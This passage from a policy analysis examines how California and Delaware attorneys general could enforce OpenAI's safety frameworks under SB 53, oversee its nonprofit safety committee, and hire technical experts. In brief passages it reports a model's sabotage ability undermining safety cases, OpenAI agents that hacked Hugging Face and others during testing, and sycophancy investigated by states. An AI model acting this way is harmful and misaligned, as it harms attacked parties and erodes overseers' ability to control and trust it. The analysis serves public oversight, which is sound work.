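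Judging how autonomous the model was is the part of the check that needs technical staff. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The outside testers' results in the system card are mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, warned that the model's skill at sabotage might weaken safety arguments based on what it cannot do, although Apollo's tests used short tasks. Irregular, a security lab, found that the model solved none of the challenges in one test of multi-stage cyberattacks. The framework's definition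 of long-range autonomy is also demanding, since the model must be able to complete something like a full cyberattack by itself.

OpenAI's approach was inconsistent in one respect. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy and still concluded that the model lacked it. An expert witness for the state would probably press this point. OpenAI could reply that the framework does not require the same caution for autonomy, and that its monitoring suggested the model was unlikely to act against the company's wishes.

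State lawyers could investigate what the framework means without much technical help. They would want drafts from before April 2025, messages about the misalignment safeguards, and records of when OpenAI noticed the ambiguity. If staff had long understood that the safeguards applied to every High cyber model, OpenAI's explanation would look much weaker. The attorney general's office would also need figures on OpenAI's internal use of the model, because the safeguards apply only to "large-scale" deployment.

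It is also unclear which framework applied. OpenAI did not publish a framework written specifically for SB 53 until 28 May 2026. Nolan treated the Preparedness Framework as binding in February, and OpenAI does not appear to have publicly named a different one at the time. If the company argued that the Preparedness Framework did not bind it, it would have to identify another framework it had published, since the duty to have one began on 1 January.

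SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements but not a failure to follow a framework. An honest misreading of the framework might therefore reduce the penalty without excusing the breach. The law also gives companies no time to fix a violation before the state sues. Business groups had asked for at least 60 days, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading*. They would probably have cited a case like this in support.

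The attorney general's office is not known to have taken any public action over the release. A representative told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a separate matter, attacks by its AI agents that summer (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

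### OpenAI's two frameworks

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which made a similar allegation much harder to bring. OpenAI identifies the document in the text as its framework under SB 53. The document also serves as the public summary of OpenAI's safety framework under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remains in use alongside it.

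The newer document has three tiers for cyber capability. The middle tier resembles High but does not require safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI must instead apply "appropriate" safety measures that bring the risk within acceptable levels. If the company released GPT-5.3-Codex today, the Midas Project could not cite the same broken commitment in the framework that SB 53 makes binding.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticized OpenAI's restructuring, called the newer framework a "watered-down version" of the older one and listed four differences. Calvin co-signed the campaign's report, so the report is not independent of the earlier criticism. The table compares the listed differences with the text of both frameworks.

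| Critics' point | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newer document drops the promise to stop development at Critical | OpenAI halts development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard | No equivalent halt | Yes |
| It weakens outside testing | OpenAI "will" work with third parties if it thinks a release warrants it and testing is available | OpenAI "may" seek outside input | Partly, since both leave the choice to OpenAI |
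| It no longer makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for key judgments | The group approves threat models and assesses thresholds and safeguards | The group makes recommendations, with no stated responsibility for thresholds | Yes, but management always had the final say |
| It covers less internal use | Covers significant internal agents that are substantially more capable than earlier systems | Mainly covers external releases, and internal use "in some cases" | Yes |

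The most important of these differences is the missing requirement to halt development. The top cyber tier in the newer framework is worded almost the same as Critical in the old one, but reaching it does not trigger a fixed response. The Frontier Governance Framework allows continued development "where the residual risk falls within acceptable levels". This implies that development might have to stop if the risk were higher, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

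This difference soon mattered, in August 2026, when OpenAI determined that its Astra models might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and paused some of its work on them. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August without first updating the Preparedness Framework to specify safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI had announced measures for Astra, including isolated testing and stronger protection for the model's weights, so it could argue that it had specified the safeguards elsewhere. An office enforcing the older framework could demand the records and test that argument, but under the newer one it would have to show that OpenAI had misjudged what level of risk was acceptable.

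The critics' list leaves out some ways the newer framework is stronger. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the older Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It adds risks from the manipulation of people and from loss of control, although OpenAI calls much of its approach to both exploratory. It also lacks the older framework's clause letting OpenAI adjust its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection.

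The newer framework also requires OpenAI to document why it accepts a model's risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer be valid. An attorney general's investigator could use this record to check whether any of those conditions later occurred and what the company did about it.

### The case for separate documents

OpenAI's main argument is that its Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework serve different purposes. When it announced the newer Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. The Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts of that approach to particular legal duties. The company can then change its own methods as the science develops without rewriting a legal document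 each time.

The laws also use different definitions from OpenAI's policy. SB 53, for example, has a fixed computing-power threshold, which the Preparedness Framework lacks. A single document for California and the EU saves work and may reduce contradictions. OpenAI (2025) had asked California to go further and treat companies that signed the EU code as compliant with the state's requirements. Other developers have also separated their documents. Anthropic already had its own policy on the risks of more capable models, but it published a separate framework for SB 53 before the law took effect.

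Cautious lawyers would probably also advise companies to make fewer voluntary safety promises if each one could lead to a penalty of up to $1 million. A separate legal framework lets a company publish ambitious goals that it might not always meet, but it gives the state less power over the most ambitious promises.

### How a company can narrow what is enforceable

A company can limit its exposure under SB 53 by choosing which document counts as its framework and by wording that document loosely. An attorney general can enforce a commitment such as "we will halt development" but has almost nothing to enforce in "we may seek expert advice". Words such as "appropriate", "sufficient" and "holistic" fall in between, because the office can challenge the company's judgment only with expert evidence.

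A framework that mainly covers released models leaves out much of what happens during training and testing, when some of the most serious incidents may occur. SB 53 requires a framework to address risks from internal use, so an attorney general could question whether covering internal use only "in some cases" is enough.

Companies can also weaken the commitments in their frameworks before a difficult release, since SB 53 does not forbid it. The office could investigate whether the published justification was honest, which is easier than deciding whether the change was wise.

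Developers other than OpenAI have these problems too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers the frameworks of five large developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and finds that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority for decisions. Some of this vagueness reflects uncertainty about how to measure the risks.

California may still be able to apply consumer protection law to a company's other public promises. If OpenAI tells customers that it follows the Preparedness Framework and does not, the state could treat that as a misleading safety claim. It would have to prove that the claim was likely to deceive, which it does not have to prove for a breach of the designated framework. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, called in August 2026 for the law to go further. Legislators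 could make comparing a release with the company's framework more useful by setting minimum commitments for every framework, such as a required response when a model reaches the company's most dangerous tier.

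## Reviewing the decisions of a company's safety committee

OpenAI's nonprofit board has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay or stop the release of a model. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can check whether the committee does that job properly. Their lawyers can determine whether it is well informed, independent and adequately staffed, mostly without technical help. They would need experts to judge whether the committee should have approved a particular model. OpenAI's nonprofit has agreed to pay for state experts to review certain corporate changes, but not to review a release.

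### How charity law gave two states a say

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In December 2024 it proposed to put its business under a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would no longer have controlled the company and would have run charitable projects in fields such as health care and education.

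Delaware and California could both object because a charity's assets were at stake. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. For OpenAI, that means all of humanity (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's charity law covers nonprofits from other states if they do business or hold assets in California.

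Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, after news of the plan came out. In April 2025, more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees, urged both states to intervene (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). A group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations separately petitioned California. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused that group of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. By then, OpenAI had already changed its plan after talks with both offices and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

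*The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* quotes the two attorneys general telling OpenAI that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely, and that their offices would enforce this. On that view, charity law covers the safety of OpenAI's models as well as its finances.

The California Attorney General (2025) agreed in the memorandum of 27 October not to object to OpenAI's restructuring, and Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection the next day. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received a stake of about 26 percent, then worth about $130 billion. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations".

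### What OpenAI agreed to

The table lists the commitments that matter most for safety. The Delaware numbers come from a compliance review by Not For Private Gain, the campaign that criticized the restructuring.

| Subject | California clause | Delaware paragraph | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions | 8 | 6 | The company's directors consider only the mission, not investors' financial interests |
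| Approval right | 9 | 7 | The committee belongs to the nonprofit and has an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions |
| Committee chair | 10 | 8 | The chair is not on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives its information |
| Power to halt | 11 | 9 | The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release |
| Resources | 13 | 11 | The company gives the nonprofit the staff and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge |
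| Separate directors | 14 | 12 | Within a year, a second director serves only on the nonprofit's board |
| Public reports | 17 | 15 | The company reports on its progress toward the mission at least once a year |
| Meetings | 18 | 16 | Nonprofit directors are available twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter |
| Notice | 19 | 17 | The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before consenting to certain corporate changes |
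| Experts | 20 | 18 | The nonprofit repays the state for expert help in reviewing those changes |

Clause 8 puts the duty to consider only the mission into the company's charter. To prove a breach, the state would have to show what directors were considering, for example with messages about revenue or a rival's launch date. Directors could answer that selling a model serves the mission because the income pays for research. Lawyers can handle this dispute about motives without an engineer.

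Under clause 9, the committee's authority comes from an unpublished document that the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024. The company and the nonprofit must also sign a contract setting out the approval right and promptly give the attorney general a copy. The office should therefore be able to see which decisions count as "safety and security", though outsiders can't.

Clause 10 entitles the chair to everything the company's board regularly receives, plus anything else the board receives about safety. If employees never tell the board about a problem, this clause gives the chair no right to hear about it.

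Clause 11 lets the committee stop a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. This gives the committee more power but makes its decisions harder to review. The state can check a release against a safety framework, but it has no similar fixed standard for these decisions. The clause refers specifically to halting a "release", but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on models still in testing. The committee can probably require safety measures during testing too, since clause 9 covers model development, but confirming that would require the unpublished documents.

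Clause 18 requires OpenAI to give the office "timely information about its operations" and progress before each meeting. The directors who must attend those meetings belong to the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee, not its safety committee. California could still question the safety committee's members under its general power to make a charity's officers testify.

The memorandum sets no penalties. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

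### Who pays for experts

OpenAI's promise to pay for experts depends on a short list in clause 19. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the mission in the company's charter
- a charter amendment that ends the nonprofit's sole right to appoint the company's directors, or materially reduces the rights of its special shares
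- a move of either headquarters out of California

Clause 20 allows the attorney general to hire experts or consultants to help review "material transactions" that require this notice. The nonprofit must repay the office's actual, reasonable and direct costs, including administrative costs. The clause sets no dollar limit, though the total must be reasonable and necessary for the review.

The office also has some control over the timetable. A notice counts as filed only when it includes all the required information, so OpenAI cannot start the 21-day period with an incomplete one. But the clauses don't give the attorney general a veto, so to stop a change, the office would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

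The list does not include model releases, committee decisions, safety incidents or new safety frameworks. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) also reads the clause as covering only transactions that require notice. California would find it hard to argue for a wider meaning, because clause 25 rules out any understanding not in the text.

Suppose OpenAI planned to sell control of the company and, in the same month, release a model with dangerous hacking abilities. The nonprofit would have to pay for bankers to advise the state on the sale, but not for security engineers to advise it on the model, even though the model might pose the greater danger to the public.

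A change to the committee's powers also appears to fall outside clause 20. Clause 11 requires "advance notice" of any material change to the committee's authority but does not specify how many days, and clause 19 does not include such a change. OpenAI could therefore weaken the committee without having to pay for the state to study the effects, unless the change also altered the charter in one of the listed ways.

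OpenAI's planned stock market listing would not require notice by itself, but it would if it came with a change of control or a cut in the nonprofit's rights.

Clause 20 does not stop the office from hiring a model tester with its own money, but the office's budget has no visible funding for monitoring OpenAI's commitments.

### Delaware's terms and the advice used in 2025

Delaware's terms are almost the same as California's. All 19 of the Delaware paragraphs in Not For Private Gain's comparison have a California counterpart. California's extra terms keep both headquarters in the state, with notice of any move, and confirm that the nonprofit holds charitable assets there. The campaign reads Delaware's paragraph on experts as having the same limit as clause 20. That limit matters more in Delaware, where a much smaller office has fewer staff to assign to technical questions.

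Jennings said that her office would monitor OpenAI every quarter alongside California and would sue if necessary. She expected a safety expert among the independent directors to report any problems immediately, according to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures*. Such reports would give the states a well-informed source inside the nonprofit, but California's memorandum does not require any director to make them.

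Delaware hired outside lawyers for its 2025 review, along with the investment bank Moelis & Company as financial adviser. Bloomberg Tax's *Delaware AG Seeking Bank to Advise on OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported that the bank would help the office value OpenAI's assets independently.

California's arrangements are less clear because the memorandum refers to the attorney general's "advisors" without naming them. Delaware Public Media reported that both attorneys general had hired an independent organization to look at OpenAI's finances, so California may have shared Moelis's work or used a different firm. California also relied on information from OpenAI and on the representation that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit.

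The known outside advice was therefore legal and financial. A bank can assess whether 26 percent of the company was a fair return for what the nonprofit gave up, but not whether the safety committee has approved a dangerous model. There appears to be no public record of either office hiring a technical adviser on AI safety for the review.

Some critics were also dissatisfied with the financial work. In 2026 a coalition asked Bonta for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the stock market listing, according to the Economic Security Project. It also asked for a review of the nonprofit's governance and OpenAI's compliance with the memorandum.

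### Process and substance

Reviewing the committee's process means examining how it reached a decision, while reviewing the substance means judging whether the decision was right. The table shows how much of each review lawyers could do.

| Question | Main evidence | Can lawyers answer it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the committee review the model before its release? | Minutes, dated approvals, release records | Yes |
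| Did it know about failed tests and incidents? | Briefing papers, messages, witnesses | Mostly, though an engineer may need to explain which omissions mattered |
| Did its members have conflicts of interest? | Board lists, investments, customer contracts | Yes |
| Did it have enough help? | Staff lists, budgets, requests for support | Mostly |
| Did members consider only the mission? | Minutes, messages, testimony | Yes, but it is hard to prove |
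| Was the model safe enough to release? | Test results, safeguards, later incidents | No |

A serious failure of process can be a breach of duty even if no harm follows. David Schizer testified as an expert on nonprofit boards in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. According to the Piedmont Exedra, Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct, whether or not the model was safe. He was not testifying that this had happened, and the jury later sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

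The state also has a legal reason to examine the committee's process first. Courts generally defer to directors who inform themselves, act in good faith and have no conflict of interest, even if their decision turns out badly. An attorney general who argued only that the committee had misjudged a model would probably face this rule as a defense. Evidence that the committee never saw a critical test result would greatly weaken that defense.

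Even a careful, independent committee can approve a dangerous model, because its members may misjudge the evidence or the tests may miss one of the model's abilities. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if, for commercial reasons, the committee failed to halt a dangerous release. To win such a case, the state would usually have to prove both the danger and the motive. Lawyers could look for evidence of the motive in company records, but they would need a specialist to establish the danger.

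Evidence of how the committee reached a decision sometimes helps show whether the decision was sound. If the committee asked for more data and then approved the model without receiving it, or if its own advisers opposed the release, a lawyer has good reason to bring in a technical expert. Calling in experts on this basis would let an office with little money save their help for the few decisions that look most doubtful.

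The office could ask for:

- the committee's minutes and the papers it received before each release
- the contract and the 2024 document that define its powers
- its requests for staff, data or delays, and the company's replies
- members' financial interests and any decisions they stayed out of
- messages telling the committee about safety incidents

Records of the committee's decisions will be more useful if OpenAI creates them at the time of each decision. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to require such records for important decisions, including evidence that the committee had considered only the mission. The memorandum does not expressly require them. Without them, lawyers would have to depend on members' memories, which may be less reliable after an incident.

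To review the substance of a committee's decisions, the office may be able to use technical work done by others. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes how four outside organizations will work inside the company to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. Their findings could help the states decide what to investigate. But the assessors work under arrangements with OpenAI, so an attorney general cannot count on them to examine the release that most concerns the state.

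### What the public record shows about the committee

Outsiders can check only a small part of what OpenAI promised. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain assessed 20 commitments and rated five "compliant" and eight "presumed compliant", the latter mostly because it had found no sign of a breach. It rated three "potentially noncompliant" and the other four partial, uncertain or not yet due. The campaign criticizes OpenAI, but its willingness to presume compliance suggests it tried to be fair. California's lawyers could settle many of the uncertain ratings by asking for documents.

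**Delays.** The best evidence that the committee uses its powers comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. In May 2026 he testified at the Musk trial that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee's requests for more information had delayed other releases. Kolter also said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

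This sworn testimony makes it hard to argue that the committee approves everything automatically. But the published excerpts do not identify the delayed models or give the dates and reasons for the delays, some of which may have come before the memorandum. A lawyer could trace each delay from the committee's request to the release and find out what changed in between. It would take technical knowledge to judge whether those changes fixed the problem, or whether the committee should have delayed other models too.

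Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members are part-time directors. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grantmaking and general operations, and it still had no chief executive in September.

At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and the company the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about staff for safety research, so the committee may still have help with oversight. Its members could be using company employees, which clause 13 allows at no cost to the nonprofit. Those employees would bring expertise, but their managers may want the model released.

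Clause 13 of the memorandum requires the company to provide what the nonprofit "reasonably requires", and the nonprofit's board settles disagreements. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review that critics published in October 2026, overstates the memorandum by saying it requires the nonprofit to staff the committee properly. If the committee never asked for staff, the company may not have broken the clause. The state would then have to argue that the directors breached their own duty of care by overseeing a large AI developer with too little help.

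The committee was less independent of management at first. When OpenAI announced it in May 2024, Altman, the company's chief executive, was one of the four directors leading it (OpenAI, 2024). He left the committee in September, when Kolter became chair.

After the restructuring, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also serve on the company's board. In LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety lead, said the committee needed more independence. Robert Bartlett of Stanford Law School saw a "pretty active role" for it on paper but said much would depend on its members and their ties to OpenAI. OpenAI did not answer the reporter's request for details on how it would protect the nonprofit's independence.

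In July 2026, OpenAI added David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY to both boards (Dina 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both companies are OpenAI customers. Under clause 15, OpenAI's own board decides whether such a relationship could compromise a director's judgment, so to object to the relationship, the state would have to challenge the board's decision.

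OpenAI then met the requirement for a second separate director about seven weeks before the October deadline. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, had joined its board and the safety committee. Christiano attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this met the requirement but calls it "the bare minimum", because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still serve on the company's board too.

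The appointment probably matters more on the committee than on the full board. Christiano has evaluated frontier models for the US government, so the committee now has at least two members who can question the company's researchers on technical points. On the day of the appointment, Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Publishing this criticism is some evidence of independence. Christiano also wrote that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is difficult while the committee's decisions remain private.

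Separate directors do not remove every conflict of interest. The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed over caution. The incentive applies to the whole nonprofit, however many directors serve only on its board.

The public does not know what OpenAI's safety committee heard before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, OpenAI staff connected suspicious activity to one of the company's tests but advised that the test did not need to stop. The company paused its cyber tests after agents crashed an internal server, then resumed them on 7 July, days before the attack. Lawyers could ask whether anyone told the committee at each of these points, but an engineer would have to judge whether the warning signs justified stopping the tests.

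OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the company's investigation of the attack. This is part of the committee's job, but the investigation may have to examine the committee's own conduct, so the states have good reason to ask their own questions. California sued the nonprofit as well as the company over the attack, under consumer protection and nuisance law, in the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

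Not For Private Gain describes the attack as a possible breach of the duty to consider only the mission. The attack alone is weak evidence of a breach, because directors who consider only the mission can still misjudge a risk. Evidence that they kept the tests running to meet a launch date would be much stronger.

OpenAI says its structure gives the nonprofit real control over safety. The OpenAI Foundation says the committee governs safety and security practices across OpenAI, including the company. It credits the two attorneys general with strengthening this arrangement, and it presented Christiano's appointment as a way to bring in people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Kolter's testimony about the delays supports OpenAI's claim, but the company has not published the details outsiders would need to test it, such as the committee's contract, its staff or the reasons for its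 decisions.

No annual report appears to have come out by early December 2026, more than 13 months after the restructuring. OpenAI may already have missed the requirement, but clause 17 only calls for reports "at least annually" and gives no date for the first, whereas clause 14 set a deadline of "within one year" for the second director. OpenAI could argue that the first report should cover a full year and so can only come out after that year ends. That argument will become weaker the longer the report takes.

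An attorney general doesn't need an expert to ask OpenAI at the next quarterly meeting when it will publish the report required by clause 17. The office could also ask OpenAI to cover the safety committee's work in the report. Clause 17 requires only that the report demonstrate progress toward the mission, so OpenAI could comply by describing its products and charitable grants without mentioning the models the committee delayed.

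## Hiring technologists and using outside experts

An attorney general's office that lacks technical skill can hire its own technologists, pay outside experts, bring in a private law firm, share work with other states, or use the findings of evaluators who already work inside AI companies. Staff technologists are the best value for everyday work, but few offices could afford one who can also judge a frontier model's most dangerous abilities. Most offices would need outside experts for that, and many of the best-qualified experts have ties to the companies.

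| Option | Cost to the state | Speed | Independence | Main legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff technologist | About $110,000 to $115,000 in salary | Months to recruit, then available at once | High, unless they own company shares | Conflict-of-interest rules |
| Consultant or expert witness | $500 to $1,000 an hour, or more | Weeks or months to sign a contract | Depends on past work and funding | Confidentiality, and the court's standards for expert evidence |
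| Private law firm | Usually a share of the money recovered | Fast once the contract is in place | Has a financial stake in the result | State lawyers must stay in control |
| Other states | Little new money | Slow to agree, then quicker | High | Different laws and confidentiality rules |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | None | The company and evaluator decide | The company controls access | No general duty to help the state |

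### What staff technologists do

Four former technology chiefs at federal agencies have described the technologist's job in detail. *Working with Technologists* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), a Georgetown Law guide for state enforcers, advises offices to involve technologists from the start of a case. The accompanying template (Georgetown Law, 2025) lists technologists' tasks from the first lead to the settlement.

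Suppose an attorney general suspects that a company exaggerated how thoroughly it tested a model's hacking ability. Before the office contacts the company, a technologist reads the system card and other public documents and judges whether the suspicion is technically plausible. The technologist also advises on what data and specialists the case would need.

The technologist then helps the lawyers write the subpoena. A vague request may let the company withhold important information. A demand for "documents about safety testing" might produce thousands of slides, while a demand for test logs, scoring code and a list of abandoned tests would produce more useful evidence. If the company objects that extracting part of a dataset is too much work, the technologist can suggest asking for all of it. The technologist can also help question the company's engineers under oath.

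When the records arrive, the technologist reads the code and databases, looks for gaps in the company's answers, and tests the public product. If the case goes to court, they check the technical parts of the complaint, explain expert reports to the lawyers, and look for contradictions to use in cross-examination.

In a settlement, the technologist turns a vague goal such as "improve transparency" into a commitment the office can check. In the Texas case against Pieces Technologies, for example, a technologist could have proposed how many summaries an auditor had to read.

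These tasks call for a generalist who can read code and explain it to lawyers. The Georgetown template distinguishes the job from ordinary IT support, so staff who run a department's computers would not automatically be suitable. Nguyen and colleagues also want technologists in leadership positions, where they can influence which cases an office takes.

### States that have hired technologists

By June 2025, at least six states were bringing in technical experts for privacy enforcement: California, Connecticut, Delaware, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas (Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Law Enforcement Enhanced By States' Tech Hiring Push* (2025)). California may be on the list because of its privacy agency, which is separate from the attorney general's office.

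That agency's deputy director of enforcement, Michael Macko, said its recent cases against Honda and the clothing company Todd Snyder examined how the companies' systems handled privacy requests. Earlier enforcement had focused on published policies. The skills used in the recent cases would help an office check a company's safety claims against its records, but they would not prepare anyone to test a model for bioweapons risk.

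Oregon based its approach partly on the Federal Trade Commission, which opened an Office of Technology in 2023. The office's technologists form a central team that helps lawyers across the agency, so one specialist can work on several cases. A state with a single technologist can also share that person across cases, but it won't have the federal team's range of skills.

Technologists can also make investigations easier for companies. Kirsten Hilton of the Oregon Department of Justice said technologists can check whether a demand is technically feasible before the office sends it. A compliance vendor told Bloomberg Government that companies would find precise questions easier to answer.

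### Pay and recruitment

Pay is the main obstacle to hiring frontier specialists. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic often advertised base salaries above $300,000 for research engineers, plus company shares. Those base salaries are more than two and a half times the salaries in New York's advertisement and Virginia's proposal. At $300,000 each, four engineers would cost almost as much as Virginia's proposed 11-person technology unit.

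Some people will accept lower pay for public service, and an office doesn't need a frontier AI researcher to write a good subpoena. But recruitment can be slow even for generalists, as it was in Colorado.

A recruit from an AI company may still own its shares. California's conflict-of-interest law bars officials from decisions that affect their own financial interests, so the office might have to keep that person off the case they understand best. The recruit may also owe their former employer a duty of confidentiality.

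Nguyen and colleagues suggest cheaper ways to get help while an office builds a team. Many states have a digital service team whose engineers already work for the government. Depending on state and agency rules, an office may also be able to borrow staff from a university or another agency, accept donated services, or ask U.S. Digital Response, a nonpartisan group that helps governments for free. These arrangements suit early research better than a long lawsuit, because a borrowed expert may have to return to their own job before the trial.

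### Consultants, academics and expert witnesses

An outside expert can advise the office privately, testify in court, or do both. A private adviser's work usually stays confidential. An expert who testifies must explain their opinions and the evidence behind them, and the company's lawyers can question them about both. An office may therefore want one expert to explore weak theories and another to testify about the strongest one.

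The California department estimates that outside computer scientists cost at least $500 an hour. At that rate, a full year's work would cost about $1 million, roughly four times as much as a position on California's SB 53 team. An office that needs an expert for more than about three months a year would therefore save money by employing one, if it can find a suitable person at state pay.

State purchasing rules can also delay contracts by requiring bids or several approvals, although some states relax these rules for lawsuits. Before an expert can see company records, the office has to check for conflicts and agree on confidentiality terms, and the company may object to anyone who also works for a competitor. An office could do much of this in advance by keeping a list of approved specialists in cybersecurity, biology, statistics and model testing.

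Academics may charge less than consultants, and some may study a question that interests the office as part of their own research. However, they usually want to publish, which is difficult when the evidence is confidential. Some also depend on AI companies for grants, computing power or access to models.

Professional evaluators have even closer ties to AI developers. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post before publication. In return, METR could examine the model's raw reasoning, which is valuable evidence. A state that wanted to hire METR for a case against OpenAI would have to find out what the agreement let METR's staff discuss and whether they feared losing future access.

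A company's lawyers could use these ties to embarrass a state witness, even though the ties do not prove bias. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A state could apply the same standard to its experts and ask about non-disclosure agreements, job offers and money from rival AI companies.

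### Private law firms paid from recoveries

A private firm can supply a whole team of lawyers and pay the experts up front. Under a contingency fee, the firm takes a share of what the state recovers and gets no fee if the state loses. Texas used private firms against Meta, and Florida is using one against OpenAI, although that firm's fee terms do not appear to be public.

A lawyer who earns more from a larger recovery might push a case further than the public interest requires. The California Supreme Court allowed contingency fees in *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010), a lawsuit by local governments against lead paint makers, on the condition that government lawyers kept control of the case, personally took part in supervising it, and could veto the private firm's decisions. An office therefore has to understand a case that it gives to a private firm, and may still need its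 own technologist to follow the firm's technical arguments.

Contingency fees also favor cases about money. A firm receiving 25 percent of the recovery would earn at most $250,000, before paying for experts, from a single SB 53 violation, which carries a maximum penalty of $1 million. A court order requiring a company to improve its testing might do more for public safety but produce no fee. Private firms are more likely to want consumer cases with many victims or thousands of misleading statements, because the penalties in those cases can add up.

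### Sharing work between states

States can split the cost of expertise. In April 2025, the attorneys general of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Indiana, New Jersey and Oregon agreed with California's privacy agency to share information, resources and staff in privacy cases. Grande (2025) reported in *State Privacy Enforcers Push For Stronger Corporate Dialogue* that enforcers in California, Colorado and Oregon were also planning to add technology experts.

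If the seven attorneys general extended their agreement to frontier AI and split a specialist's $300,000 salary equally, each would pay about $43,000. They would have to agree on who employed the specialist, which cases came first, and who could see the evidence. Each office would get only part of the specialist's time, which might be a problem if two companies had serious incidents in the same month.

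State attorneys general have long investigated data security cases together. Connecticut's office has led or joined settlement negotiations with Uber, Equifax, Experian and T-Mobile, according to TechTarget. In a joint investigation, one state can lead on the technical evidence while others interview witnesses or work on the legal claims. Working together also makes it harder for a company to give different offices different explanations.

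In June 2026, a coalition of attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI about subjects that included health data, children, older users and sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of the list. Such a broad demand could easily overwhelm a small office, since the health questions may require different experts from the questions about deep learning.

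Companies start negotiating early. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Navigating Multistate State AG Investigations* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, warns that companies' first decisions about scope and confidentiality affect the whole case. A coalition should therefore get technical advice before those talks, because it may be hard to obtain a category of test data later if its lawyers have agreed to leave it out.

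Cooperation cannot remove differences in state law, and few states have a law like SB 53. Attorneys general also belong to rival parties and may disagree about how much to restrict AI.

### The task force with OpenAI and Microsoft

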